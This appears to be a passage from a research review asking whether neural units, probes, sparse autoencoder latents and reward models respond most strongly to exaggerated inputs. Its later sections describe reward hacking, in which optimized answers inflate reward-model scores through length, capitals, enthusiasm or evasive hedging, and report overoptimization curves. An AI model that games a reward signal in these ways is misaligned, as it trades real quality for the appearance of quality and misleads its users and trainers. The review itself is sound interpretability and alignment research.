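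Alexandra Bardon and colleagues evolved pictures to activate monkey neurons that respond strongly to faces, then asked people to describe the pictures in one word. Bhalla (2022) reports in *Face neurons and super-normal stimuli* that people called them faces only about 4 percent of the time. That is well above chance, given how many words they could have chosen, but far below what one would expect of a caricature. In one test, people found the pictures no more face-like than pictures of dogs. Some of the mismatch could be a difference between species, since the neurons were from monkeys and the judgments from people.

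The generator also affects this result. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once on each of 154 recording sites or sessions in two monkeys. One search used XDream's generator, which tends to produce abstract textures, and the other used BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. The table shows how often each search significantly raised the firing rate in three areas, ordered from earliest to latest in visual processing.

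| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the last area, the two searches also ended at about the same firing rate when both succeeded. In artificial networks, by contrast, the texture generator reached higher activations in every layer, including the one that computes the class scores. Realistic objects could therefore drive many of the monkeys' neurons nearly as strongly as the texture generator's images did, but this was not true of the networks' units. The texture generator is more flexible, which may explain part of its advantage.

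Pictures from the two generators often shared a detail. At one site, the texture search produced a brown curved surface and the object search produced a bird-like animal whose neck had a similar curve. Wang and Ponce conclude that the neurons respond to local features that occur in many objects. If so, the optimized picture may not be a caricature of any whole object.

They also changed the optimized picture step by step in many directions to test how the neuron responded beyond it. After successful searches, firing followed a bell-shaped curve along 52 percent of the directions that clearly affected it, and only rose or only fell along 12 percent. After unsuccessful searches, the figures were 25 and 36 percent. A neuron can therefore seem to respond more and more to an exaggerated feature because the experiment stopped before reaching the neuron's peak response. This may be true of the face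 cells that fired most for the largest eyes.

Meaningless changes to an image can also raise responses in brains. Chong Guo and colleagues found in 2022 that small, targeted changes to pictures could disturb individual neurons in monkeys about as much as they disturb units in adversarially trained networks.

### What an optimized picture explains

Researchers mostly make these optimized images to learn what a unit responds to in ordinary use. Evans compares them to supernormal stimuli, simplified inputs that look unlike the training photographs and isolate a feature such as a pointed dog snout. A photograph of a dog contains a snout, fur and grass, so researchers can't tell from it alone which of these the unit responds to.

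But people may learn as much from real examples. Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants either optimized pictures or the photographs that activated a unit most, then asked them to predict which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. The optimized pictures helped, but the photographs helped at least as much. The more recent ratings by Zhou and colleagues don't refute this, because their raters compared only generated pictures and made no predictions.

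Top-scoring photographs are also imperfect evidence, because they come from a finite collection and may share a background or another accidental feature. Adding and removing sand with the diffusion model tested more directly what neuron 870 responds to. Removing the sand cut the neuron's activation to 0.02 and barely changed the crab.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that, through much of a standard classifier, optimized pictures and photographs activate a unit along different internal paths. An optimized picture of a dog can therefore reach a high score by a path that photographs of dogs rarely take, so its appearance may do little to explain why real dogs score as they do.

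## Do probes and sparse autoencoder latents respond most to exaggerated examples?

The researcher chooses the concept a linear probe is trained to detect, so we can check whether the highest-scoring inputs exaggerate that concept or something else. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained 148 visual probes, and the highest-scoring inputs often exaggerated both. The evidence on language models is less direct.

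### Probes that never saw the concept

To find out what their probes had learned, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a second set of probes using the first set's mistakes. For the concept "horse", they ran the first probe on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They trained the second probe to distinguish these false positives from the horseless pictures in the first probe's training set, so the second probe's training set contained no horses. They then tested both probes on new pictures, half of which contained a horse.

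The probes trained on false positives were right 74 percent of the time, averaged over all the concepts, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The two probes for each concept also had similar weight vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). The probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

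Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that accompany the concept, such as the pasture around a horse. This experiment can't establish that by itself, because the first probe selected the second one's positive examples. Those examples contain whatever raises the first probe's score, which could include horse-like features such as the legs of a cow. The second probe would then resemble the first even if the first didn't respond to backgrounds.

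In a more direct test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random pictures that did not contain the concept, and the accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 83 to 55 percent. Pictures edited like this look odd in other ways too, which may explain some of the drop, but a probe that relied mainly on the object would be unlikely to end up so close to chance.

A small example shows what this means for exaggeration. Suppose a probe reads two features, horse shape and grass. Each averages 1 in pictures with a horse and 0 in other pictures, and they vary independently with a variance of 1. The formula for Gaussian classes then gives

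*s* = horse shape + grass − 1.

| Picture | Horse shape | Grass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical horse in a field | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical horse on a beach | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Very green meadow, no horse | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Exaggerated horse in a very green meadow | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The empty meadow outscores the typical horse, and a search that can change both features will exaggerate both.

The pictures that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues optimized for their real probes fit this pattern. They contain exaggerated features of the objects, but also grass or hay for horses, water for boats and roads for cars. The researchers also removed the component that the car probe shared with its false-positive counterpart. The road and vegetation were much less prominent in the picture optimized for the remaining direction.

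However, these pictures might not have the highest possible raw scores, because the search maximized the score divided by the overall strength of the activations. Strengthening every activation equally would therefore not improve a picture's result.

Full-scale vision models also rely on accompanying features. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes an AI agent that proposes features a model might depend on, generates pictures with and without them, and compares the model's scores. The agent found that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Exaggerating the classroom background could therefore raise CLIP's "teacher" score even if the teacher stayed the same.

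### Classifier probes and mean-difference probes

The ordinary probes in this experiment are classifiers. A mean-difference probe is simpler. Its weight vector is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and its threshold lies halfway between the two averages.

In the earlier medical example, a search guided by such a probe would raise the imaginary patient's blood pressure without also making them younger. The inputs that maximize this probe should therefore be better caricatures than those that maximize a classifier probe.

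On pictures, the choice of probe made little difference. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the two kinds pointed in very similar directions and that their optimized pictures were usually indistinguishable. This is probably because features that are equally common in both sets, like age in the medical example, cancel out in a mean-difference probe, while features that are more common among the positives remain, like grass in pictures of horses.

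The table compares both with a third kind of probe, trained to match the object's outline. The last column gives the share of evidence for the concept that comes from inside that outline.

| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence from inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Mean-difference | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Outline-matching | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

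The outline-matching probe was much less accurate on ordinary pictures, but changing the background hardly affected it. Pictures optimized to activate it had less background, though it tended to respond more to textures, such as the shiny metal of cars.

More training pictures helped the classifier probes but not the mean-difference probes. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, one horse on a beach barely changes the average that a mean-difference probe uses. A classifier is also trained to classify that picture correctly, so it can move weight from the grass to the horse. With varied enough examples, a classifier probe should exaggerate the concept more and its surroundings less.

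### Reading a latent from its strongest examples

Nobody chooses the concept that a sparse autoencoder latent detects, so researchers usually work it out by running a large amount of text through the language model and reading the passages that activate the latent most. If those passages are extreme or unusual, they can mislead researchers about what the latent responds to in ordinary text.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading the top examples can be. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early Google language model, and studied which ones most activated its neurons, the network's own units. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events on particular dates, and the top sentences from novels described people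 taking objects out of pockets and bags.

Each set of sentences on its own suggests a clear concept, but the concepts are unrelated. Across 25 neurons, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern about as often for random directions in the activation space (82 percent of sets of top sentences) as for neurons (80 percent), compared with 14 percent for sets of randomly chosen sentences.

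Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences differ in topic from one dataset to another. An extreme score can therefore reflect which dataset a researcher searched.

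They recommend testing on several collections. Another safeguard is to look below the top-ranked examples, as two teams at the AI company Anthropic did by drawing examples from several levels of activation (Bricken and colleagues, 2023; Templeton and colleagues, 2024). Templeton and colleagues also had a language model rate how well an explanation fitted each passage, given how strongly the latent had responded. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that this work found the examples with the weakest activations hardest to interpret.

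To compare weak and strong activations, Paulo and Belrose divided the activations of each latent from a very small language model into ten levels, from the weakest tenth to the strongest. They took four passages from one level, added an "intruder" that did not activate the latent, and asked a judge to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents and were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent at the highest levels. A language model did better than chance even at the lowest levels.

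The examples that activate a latent most strongly show a clearer pattern than the rest, but the weaker ones usually aren't noise. A description based only on the top examples covers only the activation range where the latent is easiest to interpret.

Researchers still differ in which activation levels they sample examples from. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), whose pipeline is widely used, shows a language model 40 examples from different activation levels for each latent. *DECODE* (2026) uses 20 per latent, also spread over activation levels. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) generates its explanations from only the 10 highest-activating sentences.

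The choice probably matters more for some latents than for others. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. They gave a language model examples of places where a latent reached at least 60 percent of its maximum activation, asked it to describe the latent, and checked the descriptions against databases. Ten of the 17 latents they examined responded to an amino acid only in specific contexts. The other seven responded strongly to a particular amino acid in some places and weakly to it in many others.

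The descriptions named the right amino acid for all 17 latents. They were also right about the context for nine of the ten context-specific latents, but for only two of the six graded latents that the researchers could test. For graded latents, strong examples were therefore a poor guide to what separates a strong response from a weak one, and we would need to know that to tell whether the strong cases are exaggerated.

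### Certainty, intensity or more cues

When a detector for anger gives one passage a higher score than another, there are at least three possible reasons. The passage may leave less doubt that someone is angry, the anger may be more intense, or the passage may contain more signs of it. These usually go together, but they can come apart:

| Passage | Certainty of anger | Intensity | Number of cues |
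|---|---|---|---|
| "She was slightly annoyed." | High | Low | One |
| "She hung up and threw the phone at the wall." | Moderate | High | One |
| "Annoyed, irked and a little cross, she sighed." | High | Low | Several |

A detector that tracked certainty would give the passage with the thrown phone its lowest score, but that passage would score highest on a detector that tracked intensity. If a detector added up cues, the third passage would score highest, even though the woman in it is barely angry.

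Training data for probes usually don't include how strongly a text expresses a concept. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation on thousands of pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair have the same sentence structure, and a language model labelled the concept as present in one and absent in the other. In one pair for ambition, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and a woman says she needs her followers to see something. The labels don't distinguish very ambitious texts from mildly ambitious ones.

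A probe trained this way should mainly track how strongly the evidence favours "present" over "absent", as in the earlier arithmetic. Its score will rise with intensity if intense cases are easier to tell from the negatives. Mild ambition is easy to confuse with ordinary planning, so the most ambitious texts may well score highest. That would be because they are clearer examples, not because the probe has learned degrees of ambition.

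Paulo and Belrose used a variant of their intruder test to check whether a latent's activation tracks the degree to which something is present. All five passages activated the same latent, but one came from a different activation level, and a judge had to pick it out. If activation only indicated whether something was present, passages from different levels would look alike and the judge would do no better than chance. If it indicated degree, the judge would tell distant levels apart more easily than neighbouring ones, and would do equally well whether the intruder was the strong passage or a weak one.

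Neither prediction held. With four passages from the strongest level and an intruder from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 percent of the time. With a strong intruder among weak passages, it found the intruder only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The strong passage may be the clearest example of whatever the weak ones share, so Llama would be least likely to pick it as the intruder. That explanation is more consistent with activation reflecting certainty than intensity, but Paulo and Belrose did not test it.

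There is also some evidence that probes add up cues. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a toxicity probe's score to sparse features inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. A small set of features that recurred across prompts explained much of the score. When they switched off the features that contributed to the probe but not to the model's next word, the average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the model's next word never changed. For a truthfulness probe, the same procedure lowered the score only from 41.9 to 29.8, which suggests that this probe depends on more widely distributed features.

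If a score is mostly the sum of a few contributions, a text that triggers all of them should score higher than an ordinary toxic comment that triggers one or two. Palit and colleagues did not write such texts, so this remains a prediction.

The way a probe combines tokens also affects which texts score highest. EleutherAI, a research group, explains that a linear probe may score each token separately, use only the last one, or average the activations over a whole text. Suppose a 100-token story contains a 10-token outburst whose tokens each score 20, while the rest score 0. The story averages 2. A story with mild irritation throughout, scoring 3 on every token, averages 3. Averaging therefore favours texts saturated with a concept, while taking the highest token score favours the single outburst.

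### Changing the intensity step by step

A researcher can separate these explanations by holding the wording fixed and changing only how serious the situation is. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did something close to this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gives a mean-difference probe that contrasts each emotion with the others. To reduce the influence of unrelated features, they also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

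Sofroniew and colleagues then gave the model messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", varying only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The probe scores recorded just before the model's reply changed with the dose. For a similar message, the "terrified" probe scored higher in the model's later layers at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg.

Extra cues can't easily explain this, because only a number changed. But the experiment doesn't separate intensity from certainty. A dose of 1,000 mg is normal and gives no reason for fear, so the larger dose increases both the likelihood that fear is appropriate and the seriousness of the danger. A cleaner comparison would use several doses that are all clearly dangerous. It could also include absurd doses, such as a million milligrams, to see whether the score keeps rising, levels off or drops because the message reads like a joke.

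The model's activations do seem to represent intensity. Across the 171 emotion vectors, the direction with the most variation separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found the same kind of direction in two smaller open models. In Claude, another major direction separated high-energy emotions such as outrage from low-energy ones such as nostalgia, and it correlated with human ratings of arousal (r = 0.66).

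This concerns differences between emotions, not between mild and extreme cases of one emotion. But it suggests that a probe for outrage, trained against all other emotions, should point partly towards high energy, so more energetic outrage should score higher. A probe for nostalgia should point partly towards low energy, and the highest-scoring text might be unusually subdued.

The stories may also be exaggerated, since a model wrote them to convey a named emotion. If so, a text that resembles a typical training example could strike people as a caricature. Sofroniew and colleagues checked a sample of stories for the intended emotion, but a story could pass that check without expressing the emotion in a typical way.

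In a large collection of documents outside the stories, the passages that the probes scored highest illustrated the corresponding emotions. In the same project, the researchers also trained a classifier probe to identify a character's emotion even when the character hid it or talked about something else. It chose among 15 emotions and was right between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7 percent for random guessing. Yet its highest-scoring passages in natural documents had little discernible emotional content, and even their scores were very low. High accuracy on test examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe's highest-scoring passages contain the concept, in exaggerated form or otherwise.

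### Text optimized for a feature

Searching for the text that most activates a feature is harder than searching for a picture. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't become slightly different, so the search has to swap whole tokens and see what happens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, introduced a method that also tries to keep the text readable. It maximizes

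*f*(*t*) − *λ* · *H*(*t*),

where *f*(*t*) is the activation that text *t* produces and *H*(*t*) is how surprising a language model finds each token on average. A larger *λ* gives more natural text and usually a weaker activation. The method runs with eight values of *λ* at once, so the researcher can compare readable texts with strange ones.

Without restrictions, such a search easily produces crude exaggeration. When Thompson and colleagues searched for text that would make the model Pythia-12B produce "dog" as its next word, the results often repeated "dog" several times, so they had to ban the word from the text.

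The main example is a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search found combinations that people rarely write, such as "i.e. for example", along with misspellings such as "exmaple". Optimized texts that were about as natural as ordinary writing produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the strongest examples in 500 million tokens of real text.

Thompson and colleagues suggest that doubling up the phrases makes the neuron respond more strongly, but the texts they list don't clearly support this. One text ending with "ie example, if" produced an activation of 6.71, while an equally natural one ending with a plain "so for example" reached 7.34. The two highest activations, 10.16 and 10.13, also came from texts that end with ordinary phrases, though the words before them are odd. We can't tell from these texts how much a second cue adds, because the earlier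 words differ between them.

Many unrelated texts can activate the neuron up to about 5, but nearly all texts that activate it above 5 contain an example-related phrase. A higher activation here means greater certainty that such a phrase is present. It can hardly mean greater intensity, because phrases like "for example" don't vary in intensity.

Thompson and colleagues compared optimized text with the best match in 100 million tokens of real text for random directions in Pythia's activations. Unrestricted optimized text scored highest, but when they kept only reasonably natural optimized text, the real examples scored slightly higher.

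*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) applied this kind of search to 486 sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B. Its method builds several promising texts word by word, then improves them by swapping tokens. It beat an older method, which only swaps tokens, on 70 percent of the latents. The search strongly affects the result. Repeated runs of the older method from the same starting text typically ended at activations that differed by a fifth of the strongest real example's activation.

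Three raters, one of them a member of the team, then judged how well texts for 60 latents showed the pattern each latent responds to. With the older method, which doesn't reward readability, texts with higher activations got better ratings (correlation 0.645). Most texts that activated a latent more strongly than any real example did were interpretable. Rewarding readability didn't improve the ratings, so language seems to differ from vision, where unrestricted searches tend to produce noise.

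One reason for the correlation is that a failed search produces both a weak activation and a meaningless text. The correlation therefore doesn't show that texts keep getting more recognizable as their activation rises above that of real examples. The raters also saw each latent's explanation and strongest real examples, so they were checking for a known pattern. People who had to name the concept without help might do worse.

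Many of these texts fall between a caricature and a degenerate maximum. Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that would activate two latents at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets, and got a string of mostly disconnected words containing "Stark magnet". Tony Stark is a Marvel character, so both concepts are easy to spot, but the string isn't an exaggerated version of anything a person would write. *ContextBench* (2025) aims for more natural text by having language models help rewrite it during the search. Fluent text would be easier to compare with typical examples.

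### A direct test

None of these studies compares a detector's scores for typical and caricatured text about the same concept. The Tylenol messages vary in seriousness, but none is a caricature, and the optimized texts have no ratings of how typical or exaggerated they are.

A direct test of anger detectors could use several hundred everyday situations, each written in five versions with no anger, mild anger, ordinary anger, strong anger and cartoonish rage. The versions would have about the same length and number of angry words. Writers would also vary whether the character states the anger openly or only hints at it, so that certainty varies separately from intensity. People who don't know the detectors' scores would then rate how typical each text is, how intense the anger is and how sure they are that the character is angry.

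The researchers would record raw scores from a classifier probe, a mean-difference probe and a sparse autoencoder latent that responds to anger. If cartoonish rage scores higher than ordinary anger overall, but not among texts that people are equally certain express anger, then the detector responds to clear evidence of anger, and exaggeration raises the score only by making that evidence clearer.

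Training the probes on two contrast sets would test the peak-shift explanation. A probe trained with calm text as the contrast should respond strongly to shouting and slammed doors. Frightened people also shout, so a probe trained with frightened text as the contrast should respond less to noise and more to threats and blame.

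## Do reward models prefer exaggerated answers?

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, and the answers people rejected are its contrast set. If preferred answers tend to be warmer, longer or more emphatic than rejected ones, then by the earlier arithmetic, answers that exaggerate these traits should score higher still. Experiments support this for some features, although the highest-scoring answers are often garbled as well as exaggerated.

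### Why the score has no natural ceiling

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the usual training loss for one pair of answers as

−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)),

where *r* is the score and σ is the sigmoid. A gap of 1 between the two scores gives a loss of 0.31 and a gap of 3 gives 0.05, but no gap is large enough to bring the loss to zero.

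Disagreement among raters limits the score gap between the two answers in a pair. If 75 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1, where the predicted preference is also 75 percent. But the gaps add up across a series of answers. If each answer is slightly friendlier than the one before, and 75 percent of raters prefer the friendlier answer at each step, then after ten steps the last answer scores 11 points more than the first. The score will keep rising with friendliness unless the training pairs include answers so friendly that raters rejected them.

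Layer normalization limits the score, as it does for other detectors, but that limit is unrelated to what people would consider an ideal answer.

Some features are more likely than others to become exaggerated. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that compressing many human criteria into one number favours traits that are easy to detect, such as length, politeness and neat formatting. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also mention emojis and stock phrases in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. None of these makes an answer correct, but each can accompany answers that people like.

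### The highest-scoring words

Most searches for the input that a detector responds to most strongly could miss it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten publicly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including words, word fragments, emojis and pieces of computer code.

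Seven of the ten reward models gave their highest score to "LOVE", in capitals. The other three favoured "Love", "LIFE" and "freedom".

The capitals are better evidence of exaggeration than the word itself. "Love" is an ordinary answer to this question, and several of Google's Gemma language models also rank it as the most likely reply. "LOVE" is the same answer with more emphasis. In the reward model that ranked "freedom" first, "love" scored 2.28, "Love" 2.67 and "LOVE" 3.25. The gap between "love" and "LOVE" is about 0.6 standard deviations of that model's scores. This preference for emphasis is common but not universal. In the smallest reward model, capitals added only about 0.2 points, and another model scored "Love" higher than "LOVE".

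More intensely positive words also tended to score higher. Christian and colleagues used a published list that rates the emotional value of words from −5 to 5. In eight of the ten reward models, the score rose more steeply with emotional value among positive words than among negative ones, so scores don't seem to level off once a word is pleasant enough. However, the words were scored as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, where an extreme word is fitting. A stricter test of whether reward models favour intensity would use a question that doesn't call for it, such as how to boil an egg.

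Some high-scoring answers exaggerate a different concept. "Disputed" and "opinion" came third and fourth in one reward model's ranking, and words such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well whether the question was about the best thing ever or the worst. These words are poor examples of great things, but they resemble what a caricature of a cautious assistant would say to avoid committing to an opinion.

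Other answers are closer to degenerate maxima. In one reward model, the second-highest score went to an end-of-text marker, and the top 20 included code fragments such as ".Nullable" and "InterruptedException". The smallest reward model gave a very high score to "sonder", a real but obscure answer. The word was coined in 2012 for the realization that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own.

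### How far the reward models disagree

Christian and colleagues compared the ten reward models with people, using data from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 users, covering about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The models scored the same items as answers to a similar question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

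For a random pair of items, two reward models would give the same order about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A reward model and the website's users would agree about 65 percent of the time. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach", a book about minds and mathematics. The users' favourite was "Universe", which the reward models ranked 320th on average. The users are not a representative sample, so these differences are not necessarily errors by the reward models.

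One of the largest differences probably comes from the contrast set. Users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that terms for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject. Training then lowers the score for those terms, even in unobjectionable answers. In the same way, a reward model could learn to favour any harmless feature that rejected answers happen to lack.

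### Optimized longer answers

Trying every possible longer answer would take far too long, so Christian and colleagues used a search that swaps one token at a time. With two or three tokens, the smallest reward model's highest-scoring answers were the capitalized words "LIFE" and "LOVE" surrounded by asterisks, which mark bold text and so add more emphasis. They scored 9.4 and 9.0, about twice as much as the best single token.

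Longer searches used a prompt asking for the best thing ever. The highest-scoring result, at 9.68, calls itself the "Ultimate answer", puts "authentic Love" in bold, and ends with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another began as a sensible statement that there is no objectively best thing. After optimization it still made that point, but in broken English, with congratulations and a wish to enjoy "bespoke bliss". When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, one result included "This famous response WINS!"

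These strings exaggerate enthusiasm, friendliness and confidence, and most readers could probably tell what kind of answer they distort. But they are ungrammatical, so they fall between caricatures and degenerate maxima. Christian and colleagues call them linguistic "superstimuli", but they didn't report scores for good human answers to the same question. We therefore don't know how far the optimized strings outscore ordinary answers. The search fixed the number of tokens, so it couldn't exploit a preference for length.

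### Errors in the score and extremes beyond its range

A high score can mislead for at least two reasons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) relates both to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

One reason is that every score contains some error. Suppose that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the score equals quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. If we generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, we select for quality and for lucky errors at the same time:

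| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Half of the winner's score is error, because quality and error vary equally. In general, Gao and colleagues show that the share due to quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Choosing from more answers still improves quality, even though the score overstates how good the chosen answer is. But if errors are usually small and occasionally enormous, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and the chosen answer's quality can fall back towards the average.

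An answer that a reward model ranks first by mistake could be dull rather than exaggerated. "Sports bra" may be an example, since only one of the ten reward models ranked it first.

The other reason is that the score may track quality only within the range of the training answers. Suppose that raters compared answers of 100 to 300 words, and that longer ones were better because they left less out. A reward model that learned to add 2 points per 100 words would rank these answers correctly. But suppose that quality actually peaks at 400 words and then declines as the answers become tedious:

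| Length in words | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 6 |
| 300 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 8 | 8 |
| 600 | 12 | 6 |
| 800 | 16 | 0 |

In this example, the 800-word answer gets the highest score even though it is worse than any of the training answers and there is no random error. It is a caricature because it exaggerates the feature that set preferred answers apart from rejected ones. Raters would have to see some 800-word answers to reveal the problem, because more comparisons of answers between 100 and 300 words would not reveal it.

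Length can also mislead a reward model within the training range. Gao and colleagues give the example of answers that are longer because they contain more information. A reward model may use length as a clue to informativeness, and a language model can then raise its score by adding words without adding information or improving quality, much as when we select for errors.

### Overoptimization curves

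Overoptimization means pushing a score up past the point where quality stops improving. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, which would be expensive to get from human raters. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

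They optimized in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. In both cases, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new answers become less like the original model's. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

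With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and with the original model's average gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β are positive and depend on the proxy and the method. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement.

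For best-of-*n*, the formula gives a parabola. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at *d* = 2, or when choosing from about 150 answers. The gain would disappear entirely only when choosing from about 24 million. Best-of-*n* is therefore fairly safe in practice, because each further increase in *d* requires many more answers.

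For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The gain declines more slowly with distance, but reinforcement learning can move the model much further, since each update starts from the already changed model. The formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to selecting for errors, which lowers the initial rate of improvement. They think the eventual decline comes mainly from answers leaving the range in which the proxy tracked the gold score. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their scores held up better under optimization. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-*n* using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with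 up to 60,000.

If the range is the problem, new comparisons of the optimized answers should help. Suppose engineers divide the optimization into *k* equal stages and train a fresh reward model before each one. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, a stage of length *d*/*k* gains (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)). Together, the stages gain β*d* log *k* more than a single run. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

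We can't tell from the curves how many of the answers were caricatures. In other experiments in the same setting, the researchers saw optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The gold model is also a reward model, so if it shares the proxy's bias toward long or enthusiastic answers, both scores will rise as the answers become exaggerated, and this will look like an improvement. The measured decline could therefore be smaller than the decline people would notice.

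### What later studies added

The same hump-shaped curve appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of answers, where an answer's implicit score depends on how much more likely it has become since training began. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, their summaries first improved and then got worse. When training allowed large changes, the best results often came after only a quarter of the data.

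Length explained more of the implicit score in the smallest model than in the larger ones. It also explained more when training allowed only small changes to the model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. But a length penalty did not prevent the decline, so the models must also have exploited other features.

Training data also limit how far optimization can usefully go. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, showed that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

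√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use.

Their model treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the best of 2*M* draws is on average no more than √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above the mean, which limits the gain however the data are used. A separate argument shows that a KL divergence of *K* can't raise average quality by more than √(2*K*) standard deviations. The smaller limit applies, so the allowed divergence should grow in step with log *M*, since allowing more would bring no further gain.

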